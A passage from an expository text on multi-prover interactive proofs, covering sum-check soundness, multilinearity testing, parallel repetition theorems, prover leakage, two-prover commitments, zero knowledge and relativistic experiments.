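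The cheat passes both of the checks on its sums and fails only the comparison with $h(5,10)$.

Could it have done better? Its first message has to add up to 4, so it cannot be $X+1$. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one point. There is thus at most a 1 in 101 chance that the first challenge lands where the false polynomial has the true value, after which the prover can be honest and pass. Otherwise the prover has to defend a false value in the second round and again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of getting away with it. The probability that the verifier accepts is therefore at most

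$$\frac1{101}+\frac1{101}=\frac2{101}\approx 2\%.$$

The prover in the table comes as close to this as any prover can. It passes if either challenge is 0, which happens with probability 201/10,201. This is slightly less than 2/101 because both challenges may be 0.

The order of the messages matters because a prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could send $57X+24$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 in this field. At 5 the polynomial equals 309, or 6, which is the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on.

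The same argument applies to $m$ rounds and degree $d$. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a prover with a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\frac{dm}{|\mathbb F|}.$$

Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a slightly sharper version for variables of different degrees, in which the sum of the degrees replaces $dm$. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) notes that the error is negligible for a multilinear polynomial over a field whose size is a 128-bit prime. It also gives an example over a field of seven elements, in which a prover starts with the true sum, lies in the second round, and is caught only by the last evaluation.

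Everything so far needs only one prover, and sum-check is the main technique behind IP = PSPACE. The verifier can finish on its own if it can evaluate $h$. But for an NEXP claim, $h$ contains $\tilde A$, and computing one value of $\tilde A$ requires summing $2^s$ terms. So the verifier has to get these values from an untrusted table.

### Testing whether the table is multilinear

The sum-check bound assumes that $h$ is a polynomial of low degree, but a dishonest table for $h$ may not be one. Suppose the table contains the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 at the four points of zeros and ones, and 0 everywhere else. The true sum is still 3, but a prover can claim that it is 0 and send the zero polynomial in both rounds. The verifier notices only if its two challenges pick one of the three points with value 1, which happens with probability 3 in 10,201.

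The verifier therefore has to test whether the table for $\tilde A$ is multilinear. Because it would almost certainly miss a change to a single entry, it can only check that the table agrees with some multilinear polynomial at nearly all points. This is enough for the proof to work.

The test uses axis-parallel lines, along which only one coordinate varies. On such a line, a multilinear polynomial is a linear function, $ax+b$. In the test by Babai and colleagues, the verifier picks random lines in each of the $s$ directions, reads the table at several random points on each line, and rejects if the values on any line do not fit a linear function. A multilinear table always passes.

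A line is wrong if every linear function differs from the table on more than a fraction $\delta$ of the line's points. The verifier picks $t/\varepsilon$ lines in each direction and $t/\delta+2$ points on each line. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the lines in some direction are wrong, the table passes with probability at most $2e^{-t}$. This is because the chance of picking no wrong line is at most $e^{-t}$, and so is the chance of picking a wrong line but seeing only points that fit a single linear function.

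It remains to show that a table with few wrong lines is close to a multilinear polynomial. Babai and colleagues proved that the two agree on all but a fraction

$$\delta'=3s^2\Big(\varepsilon+\delta+\frac1N\Big)$$

of the points, where $N$ is the number of values that each coordinate can take. Their proof requires $\varepsilon\le 1/(800s^3)$, $\delta\le 1/(400s^2)$ and $N\ge 40s^2$.

The proof goes from lines to planes and so on up to the whole space. If the table is close to multilinear on enough parallel slices, joining two of the slices by straight lines gives a polynomial that fits a space of one more dimension. However, the fit gets worse each time. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, point out that the error would grow exponentially with the dimension, and they credit Babai and colleagues with the key idea for preventing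 this, a self-improvement lemma. By this lemma, if most lines are not wrong and the table agrees with a multilinear polynomial on at least half of the points, then it agrees with that polynomial almost everywhere.

To see why, call a point bad if the table and the polynomial differ there. On a typical line through a bad point, the table follows a linear function different from the polynomial's. Two different linear functions agree at no more than one point, so nearly all the other points on that line are also bad. The bad points therefore include nearly every point on the lines through them. But a combinatorial inequality shows that any set filling at most half of the space grows by a factor of at least $1+1/(2s)$ when one adds all the points on lines through it. Both can be true only if the set of bad points is very small.

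The number of questions is polynomial but large. With the largest values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that the proof allows, the verifier asks about $320{,}000\,s^6t^2$ questions. For $s=10$ and $t=5$, that is eight trillion questions about an assignment with 1,024 values. If the field is large, the verifier can then be almost 99% sure that the table agrees with a multilinear polynomial on more than 99% of the points. With $t=5$, reading the whole assignment is quicker for every $s$ below 59. From there on, the test is quicker, and its advantage grows exponentially with $s$.

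Szegedy soon found a more efficient test. Ito and Vidick describe a simple version for three provers. Half the time, the verifier sends all three the same random point and checks that their answers match. Otherwise, it sends each prover one of three points on a random axis-parallel line and checks that the answers fit a linear function. If provers that answer from fixed tables pass with probability $1-\varepsilon$, their answers agree with one multilinear polynomial on all but roughly an $s^2\varepsilon$ fraction of the points, up to a constant factor. Ito and Vidick proved that a version of this test stays sound when the provers share entanglement.

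### The final questions and the second prover

Once the table has passed the test, the verifier runs sum-check with $m$ random challenges. Together the challenges form a random point, and three parts of this point replace the names $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. The verifier looks up the table's values at these three parts, substitutes them into $f$, and compares the result with the last value from sum-check.

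Each of the three points is uniformly random, so each has probability at most $\delta'$ of landing where the table differs from its multilinear polynomial. The verifier therefore reads a wrong value with probability at most $3\delta'$. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) notes that this is why the protocol does not need to correct errors in the table. If the verifier had to know the value at one particular point, a liar could put an error there.

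All this assumes a real oracle, but the verifier has only provers. It runs sum-check with prover 1 and also asks prover 1 every question about the table. By the end, prover 1 has seen all the challenges, so it knows which value the verifier will compare and may be able to make up three answers that give that value. As in the simpler protocols, the verifier therefore picks one of its questions about the table at random, repeats it to prover 2, and compares the answers. Prover 2 receives a single random point and cannot tell whether it came from a line in the multilinearity test or from the end of sum-check. The verifier can announce its sum-check challenges openly, but it has to hide from prover 1 which question goes to prover 2.

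The following table lists the chance that each step fails to expose a false claim in the version over a finite field. Here $q$ is the number of questions about the table.

| Step | How a false claim can get through | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the $2^m$ conditions into one sum | The violations cancel out | 1/2 |
| Multilinearity test | The verifier misses the wrong lines | $2e^{-t}$ |
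| Sum-check | A false polynomial has the true value at a challenge | $dm/\lvert\mathbb F\rvert$ |
| Three final values | The table has an error at one of the points | $3\delta'$ |
| Comparison with prover 2 | Prover 1 changed one answer, and the verifier compared a different one | $1-1/q$ |

With sensible parameters, the first four errors add up to an $e$ not far above 1/2. By the argument for replacing an oracle with provers, two provers can then get a false claim accepted with probability at most $1-(1-e)/q$. Because $q$ is polynomial, polynomially many repetitions are enough to make this error small.

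In the version over the integers, the sum of squares removes the error of 1/2. The verifier draws its challenges from the numbers 0 to $N-1$, and Babai and colleagues show that the values of the multilinear extension then stay below $(2N)^s$ in size. For $s=100$ and $N$ equal to a million, a value can have about 2,100 bits.

Sum-check takes $m$ rounds, since the prover must send each polynomial before it sees the next challenge. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes a way to avoid these successive rounds by using two provers. The verifier tosses all its coins at the start and asks prover 1 for a transcript of the entire conversation. It then picks a random round and asks prover 2 for the transcript up to that round, revealing only the coin tosses that the original provers' messages could have depended on by then. If prover 1 used a later challenge to choose an earlier message, the two transcripts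 may differ. Ito and Vidick cite a stronger result by Feige and Lovász, which gives every NEXP claim a protocol with two provers, one round and an exponentially small error.

### What the provers and the verifier have to compute

The honest provers first have to agree on one satisfying assignment. Prover 1 then computes values of the assignment's multilinear extension, each of which is a sum of $2^s$ terms. It also computes the sum-check messages, the first of which is a sum over $2^{m-1}$ points. Prover 2 computes one value of the extension.

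Suppose $s=100$, $m=400$ and the degree is 50. The prover's first message is a sum over more than $10^{120}$ points. The verifier receives 400 polynomials with 51 coefficients each, which is about one megabyte if a coefficient takes 402 bits. It evaluates each polynomial at 0, at 1 and at the challenge. According to the MIT notes, the verifier's time in sum-check grows in proportion to the number of variables and the degree, apart from a factor for field arithmetic, while the prover's time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The multilinearity test adds a polynomial number of questions, and the last step adds a single evaluation of $f$, which has a formula of polynomial length.

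For a claim in EXP, honest provers need only exponential time. The machine's run involves no guessing, so there is only one grid, and provers who compute it separately will agree. A machine for a claim in NEXP may have several accepting runs, and the provers have to choose the same one. Babai and colleagues credit Gábor Tardos with a solution in which the provers take the accepting run that comes first in alphabetical order. The provers find this run bit by bit in exponential time, using an oracle for NP to which they may send exponentially long questions. Babai and colleagues did not know whether provers who can only answer NEXP questions would be powerful enough.

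The result for EXP implies that if every problem in EXP had circuits of polynomial size, then EXP would be contained in MA, the class of problems whose true claims have short written proofs that a verifier can check with the help of coin tosses. The proof would consist of a circuit for each honest prover, and the verifier would run these circuits on its questions. A circuit is a fixed function, like an oracle, so the verifier would not have to keep the circuits apart. Few complexity theorists expect MA to contain EXP.

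### From NEXP to the PCP theorem

In terms of written proofs, the theorem means that every NEXP claim has an exponentially long proof that a verifier can check with polynomially many coin tosses, reading only polynomially many bits. Lecture notes from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research call this an exponential version of the PCP theorem. Researchers then applied the method to NP, where the original proof has only polynomial length and about $\log n$ coin tosses are enough to pick any bit of it. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wanted to check long mathematical proofs and computer programs quickly. Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy wanted to show that even approximating the size of the largest clique in a graph (a set of vertices that are all joined to each other) is hard. According to Beame and Sabharwal's *The PCP Theorem* (2004), Babai's group needed on the order of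 $\log n$ coin tosses and $\log^3 n$ bits of the proof, and Feige's group needed on the order of $\log n\log\log n$ of each. Arora and Safra, and then Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, reduced the number of bits to a constant and kept the coin tosses at the order of $\log n$, which is the PCP theorem. Later protocols also replaced the multilinearity test with a more efficient test for polynomials of low total degree. *NEEXP in MIP\** (2019) uses this test to check proofs of doubly exponential length.

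### Beyond short written proofs

If the verifier tossed no coins, it would gain nothing from having several provers. The provers could predict every question, so one of them could write out the entire conversation in advance for the verifier to check. They could then establish only claims in NP. With coin tosses and provers that cannot communicate with each other, the verifier can check every claim in NEXP. NEXP is strictly larger than NP by the theorem of Seiferas, Fischer and Meyer, so the gain does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

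Oracle-3-satisfiability is itself an example. If all its true claims had polynomial-length written proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm could check, the problem would be in NP. Since we can translate every NEXP problem into this one, all of NEXP would then be in NP, contradicting the theorem. Any format for short written proofs will therefore fail for some of the problem's satisfiable formulas, but two isolated provers can still convince the verifier that those formulas are satisfiable.

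## Repeating the test to reduce the chance of error

Two provers who defend the eight contradictory clauses pass the clause-variable game 23 times in 24, and provers defending a false claim can pass even more often in the protocol for NEXP. The verifier has to repeat the test to be reasonably sure. It can play the rounds one after another or send each prover all of that prover's questions at once. The second way saves time but gives the provers new ways to cheat.

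### One round after another

Suppose a game has value $v$, and let $W_j$ be the event that the provers pass round $j$. If the rounds follow one another, the errors multiply:

$$\Pr[W_1\land\dots\land W_n]=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\Pr[W_j\mid W_1\land\dots\land W_{j-1}]\;\le\;v^n .$$

No factor exceeds $v$, even if the provers remember all the earlier rounds and share their memories before round $j$ begins. Those memories determine how each prover will answer every possible question in round $j$, which gives two tables of answers for the original game. The verifier chooses its questions with new coin tosses, independent of anything the provers remember, so the provers win with these tables with probability at most $v$.

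In the eight-clause game, 26 rounds reduce the error to 33.1%, just below 1/3, and 109 rounds reduce it to 0.97%. The verifier can stop at the first failure, which takes 24 rounds on average if the provers cheat as well as they can. The same argument works for any number of provers, and for provers who share entanglement if $v$ is their best chance of winning one round using that entanglement.

### All the questions at once

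In parallel repetition, the verifier draws $n$ independent pairs of questions and sends prover 1 the first question from each pair and prover 2 the second. Each prover replies with $n$ answers, and the verifier accepts if the provers win every copy of the game. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026) explains that the aim is to reduce the error without adding provers or rounds.

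The verifier treats the copies separately, but a prover can let its answer in the first copy depend on its question in the second. According to Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition*, researchers at first conjectured that the error would still be at most $v^n$. Fortnow refuted this with a game that provers can win twice in parallel with probability above $v^2$. Feige then found a game for which two copies have the same error as one.

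In Feige's game, the verifier tosses a separate coin for each prover and tells each one only its own result, 0 or 1. Each prover must make a claim about one of the coins, such as "prover 1 got 0". They win if they make the same claim and it is true. The course notes *11/07 lecture* (2005) give a strategy in which prover 1 always states its own result and prover 2 always claims that prover 1 got 0. This strategy wins half the time.

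No strategy does better. To win, one prover must name its own coin and the other must guess that coin correctly. Each prover may get a 0 or a 1, so they have four cases to plan for. Suppose they plan to name the other prover's coin in $k$ of these cases. Each case arises half the time, and a guess is right half the time, so the chance that anyone guesses correctly is at most $k/4$. The chance that anyone names their own coin is at most $(4-k)/2$. Winning requires both, so the provers win at most half the time, by the first bound if $k$ is 2 or less and by the second if $k$ is 3 or 4.

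Now the verifier plays two copies at once. Prover 1 gets the results $x_1$ and $x_2$, and prover 2 gets $y_1$ and $y_2$. They answer as follows.

| Copy | Prover 1's claim | Prover 2's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prover 1 got $x_1$ | Prover 1 got $y_2$ |
| 2 | Prover 2 got $x_1$ | Prover 2 got $y_2$ |

If $x_1=y_2$, all four claims are true and the provers win both copies. Otherwise, they lose both. They therefore win the repeated game with probability 1/2. They cannot do better, because they would then win the first copy more than half the time, which is impossible. They still win each copy only half the time, but their wins in the two copies always coincide. If the copies were played in sequence, prover 2 would have to answer in the first round before learning $y_2$, and the provers would win both rounds with probability at most 1/4.

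### The theorems of Raz, Holenstein and Rao

Verbitsky showed that the value of the repeated game always tends to zero if $v$ is below 1. Feige and Lovász conjectured that it falls exponentially, and Raz proved it. Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, states the theorem for a game $G$ of value at most $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon\le 1/2$:

$$\mathrm{val}(G^{\otimes n})\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon^{c})^{\alpha n/s}.$$

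Here $G^{\otimes n}$ is the game with $n$ parallel copies, $s$ is essentially the number of bits in the two provers' answers to one copy, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants that do not depend on the game. Raz's proof gave $c=32$. Holenstein found a much shorter proof, improved $c$ to 3 and worked out the constants:

$$\mathrm{val}(G^{\otimes n})\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{(1-v)^3}{6000}\Big)^{n/\log_2(|A||B|)},$$

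where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers.

Any bound on the error after repetition that holds for all games must depend on the answer length. Feige and Verbitsky, in *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition*, showed that no fixed number of copies is enough to reduce the error from one constant to another in every game. Their games have value at most 3/4, but the provers can still win all of about $\log S/\log\log S$ copies with probability at least 1/8, where $S$ is the number of possible answers.

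For the eight-clause game, Holenstein's formula guarantees an error below 1% only after about 1.5 billion parallel copies, while 109 rounds in sequence are enough for the same guarantee. The formula gives only an upper bound, and the provers' actual chance of winning the parallel copies may be much lower.

Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, obtained a better bound for projection games, in which one prover's answer leaves the other only one acceptable answer. The clause-variable game is one, since prover 1's three values fix the value that prover 2 must give. Rao's bound is

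$$\mathrm{val}(G^{\otimes n})\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon/2)^{\alpha\varepsilon n},$$

with no dependence on the answer length. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* compares it with a later bound by Dinur and Steurer, which has explicit constants: the value is at most $\big(2\sqrt v/(1+v)\big)^{n/2}$. For the eight-clause game, this guarantees an error below 1% after about 41,000 copies.

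For projection games in general, a better proof could not bring this down to roughly the number of rounds needed in sequence. In *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, Raz analysed the earlier graph-colouring protocol with two colours and a ring of $m$ vertices, where $m$ is odd and no such colouring exists. The value is $1-1/(2m)$, so exposing the provers in sequence takes on the order of $m$ rounds. With $n$ copies in parallel, their chance of failing grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n/m$, so exposing them takes on the order of $m^2$ copies. Rao's bound is therefore the best possible for projection games, apart from the constant.

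### Why another copy looks almost like a fresh game

Holenstein's and Rao's proofs both rely on the claim that, even when we know that the provers have won a few copies, there is another copy that they win with probability not much above $v$.

Let $W$ be the event that they win $m$ particular copies. If, given $W$, they won each remaining copy with probability well above $v$, they could cheat in a single game.

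1. Beforehand, they agree on a copy $j$ outside the $m$ copies.
2. When the real questions $x$ and $y$ arrive, each prover puts its own question in position $j$.
3. They use shared random bits to make up the other questions, so that the whole list looks like one for which $W$ happened.
4. Each prover gives the answer that its strategy for $n$ copies would give in position $j$.

They would win the single game with probability above $v$, which is impossible.

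The third step needs two things to be true. First, learning that $W$ happened must not tell us much about the questions in copy $j$, or real questions would look out of place there. Let $d_j$ be the most by which this knowledge can change the probability of any event concerning these questions. Holenstein uses the inequality

$$\sum_j d_j^2\;\le\;\log_2\frac1{\Pr[W]} .$$

If $W$ has probability 1/1,024, the right-hand side is 10. With 10,000 copies, the average $d_j$ is then at most about 0.03.

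The provers must also make up matching lists without talking. From their shared bits, they both generate the questions and answers for the $m$ winning copies. For each remaining copy except $j$, a shared coin determines whether they both generate prover 1's question or prover 2's. Once they agree on this record, each can fill in its own missing questions privately. The right record depends slightly on both $x$ and $y$, but each prover knows only one of them. Holenstein's main simplification is a lemma showing that they will still agree with high probability if this dependence is weak enough.

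The theorem depends on the answer length because the record includes answers. Fixing $ms$ bits of answers can distort the other copies as much as conditioning on an event of probability $2^{-ms}$. Rao showed that in a projection game, provers who win often must give a few of their answers much more often than the rest, so fixing the answers distorts the other copies less.

We can now pick the copies one at a time. As long as the chance of winning all the copies picked so far is not tiny, there is another copy that the provers win with probability at most $1-\varepsilon/2$, given that they win those. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the chance of winning every copy falls exponentially with the number of copies.

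### Provers who share entanglement

This proof does not carry over directly to entangled provers, who would have to recreate a shared quantum state as well as a list of questions. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) gives an example in which each prover's part of the state is the same whatever the questions are, but the two parts together depend on both questions. The classical measure of dependence is then zero, even though isolated provers cannot prepare the state.

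Cleve, Slofstra, Unger and Upadhyay proved that the errors multiply exactly for entangled provers in XOR games, where each answer is one bit and the verifier looks only at whether the two bits are equal. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) shows that this does not hold for all games with one-bit answers. For general games, the best result for ten years was Yuen's *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games*, where the bound for $n$ copies falls in proportion to $\log n/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many copies.

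In August 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of exponential decay for every two-prover entangled game of value below 1. Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives the bound as

$$\exp\!\Big(-c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{13}}{\varepsilon+\ln(|A||B|)}\,n\Big).$$

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI model found the argument and then formalised it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The day after the announcement, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct but did not yet understand it, and complained that the write-up buried its central idea.

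Later work makes the result easier to trust. Within weeks, Song's *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) reduced the exponent from 13 to 3, matching Holenstein's. For $\varepsilon=1/24$, this changes the rate by a factor of about 63 trillion, ignoring constants. Jain then proved the same cubic rate in a different way, though with one of Song's tools.

*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a manuscript on Anthropic's website, instead starts from a theorem of Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen about anchored games, which are also used in the proof of MIP* = RE. To anchor a game, the verifier blanks out each question with probability $\beta$ and accepts automatically if either prover gets a blank. This raises the value from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-(1-\beta)^2\varepsilon$, but makes the repeated game much easier to analyse.

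### Three or more provers

For three or more provers, no one has proved exponential decay in general. According to *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025), the only known bound for all such games is $1/\alpha(n)$, where $\alpha$ is now the inverse Ackermann function. This function tends to infinity but stays below 5 for any number of copies anyone could send.

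A game named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger (GHZ) shows the difficulty. The verifier sends three provers one bit each, choosing among 000, 011, 101 and 110, and each prover replies with a bit. To win, their replies must add up to an even number for 000 and an odd number for the other three. Each prover sees a 0 in two of the four cases and a 1 in the other two, so its replies over all four add up to an even number. Winning all four cases would require an odd total, so the provers can win at most three.

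A game is connected if one can get from any possible set of questions to any other by changing one prover's question at a time, with every set along the way also possible. The information-theoretic proof works for connected games and gives exponential decay. The GHZ game is not connected, because no two of its four question triples differ in only one bit.

Researchers have made progress on particular classes of games. In *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025), Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues proved a bound of one over a repeated logarithm of $n$ for a class that includes all three-prover games in which the questions of every two provers are connected. In *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (2026), Liu, Lovett and Mittal proved a bound of $\exp(-n^c)$, for large $n$, for three-prover games with the GHZ questions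 and any rule for accepting. Braverman and Minzer proved fully exponential decay for XOR games with any number of provers, which include the GHZ game itself.

A general proof that repetition reduces error must use more than the fact that the provers cannot send messages. In *(A Counterexample to) Parallel Repetition for Non-Signaling Multi-Player Games*, Holmgren and Yang allowed three provers any correlation that does not let them communicate, including correlations that entanglement cannot produce. In their game, these provers can win with probability 2/3 however many copies the verifier sends.

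A verifier can avoid the problem by first replacing the many provers with two, as described earlier. Prover 1's answers then determine the answer prover 2 must give, so the result is a projection game and Rao's theorem applies.

### Rounds or longer questions

In the eight-clause game, one copy takes nine bits: three to name the clause, two to name the variable, and four for the answers. Playing 109 rounds takes 981 bits and 109 exchanges of messages. Playing 41,000 copies in parallel takes about 46 kilobytes but only one exchange. The longer messages are worth sending if each exchange is slow, or if the verifier can keep the provers apart only once.

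Parallel repetition is a bad choice if somebody has to write out the whole game, as in proofs that an optimisation problem is hard to approximate. The eight-clause game has 24 possible pairs of questions, and 20 copies have $24^{20}$, or about $4\times10^{27}$. Polynomial-size constructions can therefore use only a fixed number of copies. Moshkovitz, in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, makes each copy reduce the error by more. She first modifies the game so that the errors of the copies multiply, up to an arbitrarily small added term.

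The choice also depends on whether honest provers make occasional mistakes. If they pass one copy 99% of the time, they pass 109 rounds in a row only a third of the time and almost never win all 41,000 copies. The verifier should then accept if the provers win at least, say, 97.5% of the copies. Rao proved that the chance of winning a fraction noticeably above $v$ falls exponentially with $n$ in parallel repetition too, and Jain proved a similar bound for entangled provers. In sequence, this rule requires more than 109 rounds, but standard bounds on repeated trials give the number needed for any number of provers.

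## Keeping the provers from communicating

Every error bound so far assumes that the provers exchange nothing during a round. In the eight-clause game, a single bit sent from prover 1 to prover 2 raises their chance of winning from 23/24 to 1. Both provers answer "true" for every variable unless prover 1 gets the one clause that "true, true, true" violates. In that case, prover 1 signals prover 2 and both answer "false", which makes the clause true.

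The trick works for every 3-SAT formula. If an assignment violates a clause, reversing all three values makes the clause true. Every clause is therefore true under the assignment, its opposite, or both, so the provers can pass any number of rounds on any formula if one bit leaks in each round.

### What a leaked bit is worth

Repetition does help if the total leak is limited. Suppose that the provers win with probability $p$ when they may exchange $L$ bits. They could also try to manage without the exchange. Beforehand, they use their shared random bits to guess all $L$ bits. Each prover then acts as if the guess were right and checks it against the bits that it would have sent itself. The guess is right with probability $2^{-L}$, whatever the questions are, and in that case the provers do just what they would have done if they could talk. Isolated provers can thus win with probability at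 least $2^{-L}p$. If $s$ is the soundness error for isolated provers, it follows that

$$p\;\le\;2^{L}s .$$

After 109 rounds of the eight-clause game, the error is 0.97%, and one leaked bit in total can raise it to at most 1.93%. The verifier needs about 16 more sequential rounds to offset each further leaked bit, or about 6,100 more parallel copies to get the same guarantee from Dinur and Steurer's bound.

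The factor $2^L$ is the number of possible exchanges, including silence. If prover 1 can send a single pulse in one of the 109 rounds, or none at all, the factor is 110 and the bound guarantees nothing. The pulse may help the provers far less than the factor allows. If prover 1 saves it for the first time it gets the violated clause, the provers win all 109 rounds with a probability of only about 1.45%.

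*Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) uses the guessing argument to show that MIP = NEXP does not depend on perfect isolation. For any polynomial $p$, every problem in NEXP has a one-round protocol with two provers whose error is at most 1/2 even if the provers exchange $p(n)$ bits. The verifier starts from a protocol with constant-length answers and runs many copies in parallel, with the number of copies proportional to the number $L$ of leaked bits. By Raz's theorem, this repetition reduces the error by more than the factor of $2^L$ by which the leak can increase it.

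The questions must also get longer. If the provers can exchange as many bits as a question contains, they can tell each other their questions. A one-round protocol can then check only problems in AM, the class of problems that a verifier can check with a single prover in a fixed number of rounds.

Asadi and colleagues prove the same for RE and entangled provers. They rely on a theorem by Jain and Kundu about entangled provers who communicate. The theorem requires the verifier's two questions to be independent. Without entanglement, independent questions would limit the verifier to AM, but Natarajan and Zhang had shown that entangled provers can prove that a program halts even when the questions are independent.

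If only prover 1 can send bits, and only after it has received its question, another method uses shorter questions. A message of $\ell$ bits at most selects which of $2^\ell$ prepared assignments prover 2 uses. Suppose that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $1/2^{\ell+1}$ of the constraints. Then at least half of the constraints are false under all the prepared assignments. When the verifier picks one of these constraints, it catches the provers with probability at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of variables in a constraint, just as in the clause-variable game. The error is therefore at most $1-1/(2k)$. No 3-SAT formula is that far from satisfiable, so the verifier needs a version of the PCP theorem with a much smaller error.

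For NP, Asadi and colleagues construct a protocol whose questions are only slightly longer than $2\log n$ bits and whose error is at most 3/4 even if a constant number of bits leak. If the leak grows in proportion to $\log n$ and the question length can grow no faster than that, the error bound they can prove approaches 1 as $n$ increases. Nobody knows exactly how much leakage removes the advantage of a second prover. In all of these results, the verifier must know a limit on the leak before it designs the questions.

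### Secrets without hard problems

Ben-Or and colleagues needed to isolate the provers for a commitment scheme, in which one prover commits to a hidden bit and the other reveals it later. The scheme uses arithmetic modulo 3.

1. The provers share a random number $r$, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier picks a secret bit $c$ and sends it to prover 1.
2. To commit to a bit $m$, prover 1 sends $m+r$ if $c=0$ and $m-r$ if $c=1$.
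3. To open the commitment, prover 2 sends $r$, and the verifier works out $m$.

Before the opening, the verifier learns nothing about $m$, because prover 1's message is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whether $m$ is 0 or 1. Prover 2 cannot reliably change the bit, because it does not know $c$. Take $r=2$ and $m=0$. Prover 1 sends 2 if $c=0$ and 1 if $c=1$. To pretend that the bit was 1, prover 2 would have to send 1 if $c=0$ and 0 if $c=1$, so it succeeds only half the time. With $n$ separate commitments to the same bit, its chance falls to $2^{-n}$. But if prover 2 learns $c$, it can open a single commitment as either 0 or 1.

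Commitments make zero-knowledge proofs possible for everything in NP. Ben-Or and colleagues adapt Manuel Blum's protocol for proving that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once. Prover 1 shuffles the vertices and commits to the shuffle and to a table of which shuffled vertices share an edge. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, prover 2 opens everything, and the verifier checks that the table describes the right graph. On tails, prover 2 opens only the entries that form the cycle. If the graph has no such cycle, the provers fail at least one of the two tests unless they cheat on a commitment. The verifier learns nothing about where the cycle runs, because it sees either a random shuffle or a cycle through shuffled vertices, but not both.

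Ostrovsky and Wigderson showed that single-prover zero-knowledge proofs for NP require one-way functions. Even then, the proofs hide the secret only from a verifier with limited computing power. Two-prover proofs hide it from any verifier, and Ben-Or and colleagues extended them to NEXP, the class of all problems that two provers can prove. *Spatial Isolation Implies Zero Knowledge Even in a Quantum World* (Chiesa, Forbes and colleagues, 2018) constructs zero-knowledge proofs for NEXP that remain sound even if the provers share entanglement.

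Isolating the provers protects only the verifier in these protocols. If the customer's two bank cards can communicate inside the machine, the bank may accept an impostor, but an honest customer's secret stays safe.

### The verifier as messenger

Keeping the provers in separate rooms does not stop them from communicating if the verifier carries messages between them. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, by Crépeau and Yang, illustrates this with the Ridiculous Protocol. The verifier sends prover 1 a random string, forwards prover 1's reply to prover 2, and accepts if prover 2 returns the original string. Prover 1 can reply with the string itself, which the verifier then delivers to prover 2. So it would be wrong to argue that the provers almost always fail because they cannot communicate and only prover 1 has seen the string.

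Real protocols contain subtler versions of this mistake. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier may try to learn more than it should by claiming to check one of prover 1's answers while asking prover 2 something new. To prevent this, some protocols have prover 1 attach a code certifying the question. The verifier passes both to prover 2, who answers only if the code is right. But a dishonest prover 1 can hide a message for prover 2 in the code. Crépeau and Yang say in *New Perspectives on Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (2018) that the 1988 paper already uses certified questions of this kind. They do not claim that these protocols are unsound, but they found no published proof that rules out this channel.

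The simplest way to keep the verifier from passing information between provers is to have it choose all its questions before it hears any answers. The protocol for NEXP by Babai and colleagues can work this way, because the verifier draws its questions and challenges from its own coin tosses. Crépeau, Salvail, Simard and Tapp proposed a less strict rule, under which the verifier's messages to a group of provers may not depend on answers from provers outside the group. Crépeau and Yang give every prover its own verifier. These verifiers share random bits but cannot communicate during the questioning, and another verifier later reads their records and decides whether to accept.

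### Distance and clocks

With a verifier next to each prover, one can also enforce isolation by distance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Two verifiers who stand 300 metres apart send their questions at the same moment and accept only answers that arrive within 1,000 nanoseconds. Information about one question then cannot reach the other site in time to affect the answer there. The verifiers must trust their own clocks and positions, but they don't need to know where the provers are.

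Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) carried out the first experiment of this kind in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*. They simplified a protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019), in which the provers claim they can colour a graph with three colours. The provers write each colour, numbered 0 to 2, as the sum of two labels modulo 3. Each verifier asks its prover for either the first or the second labels of two vertices joined by an edge. If the verifiers ask about the same edge but different labels, they can add each vertex's two labels and check that the colours differ. If they ask for the same labels of edges that share a vertex, they can check that the provers agree on that vertex's label.

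Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, divided the work between the provers as in 1988. Prover 1 commits to the colours of all the vertices, and prover 2 opens the commitments for the two ends of a random edge. Both teams used a graph of 588 vertices and 1,097 edges and chose the number of rounds to give an error of about $e^{-100}$.

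| | Alikhani and colleagues, short distance | Alikhani and colleagues, long distance | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
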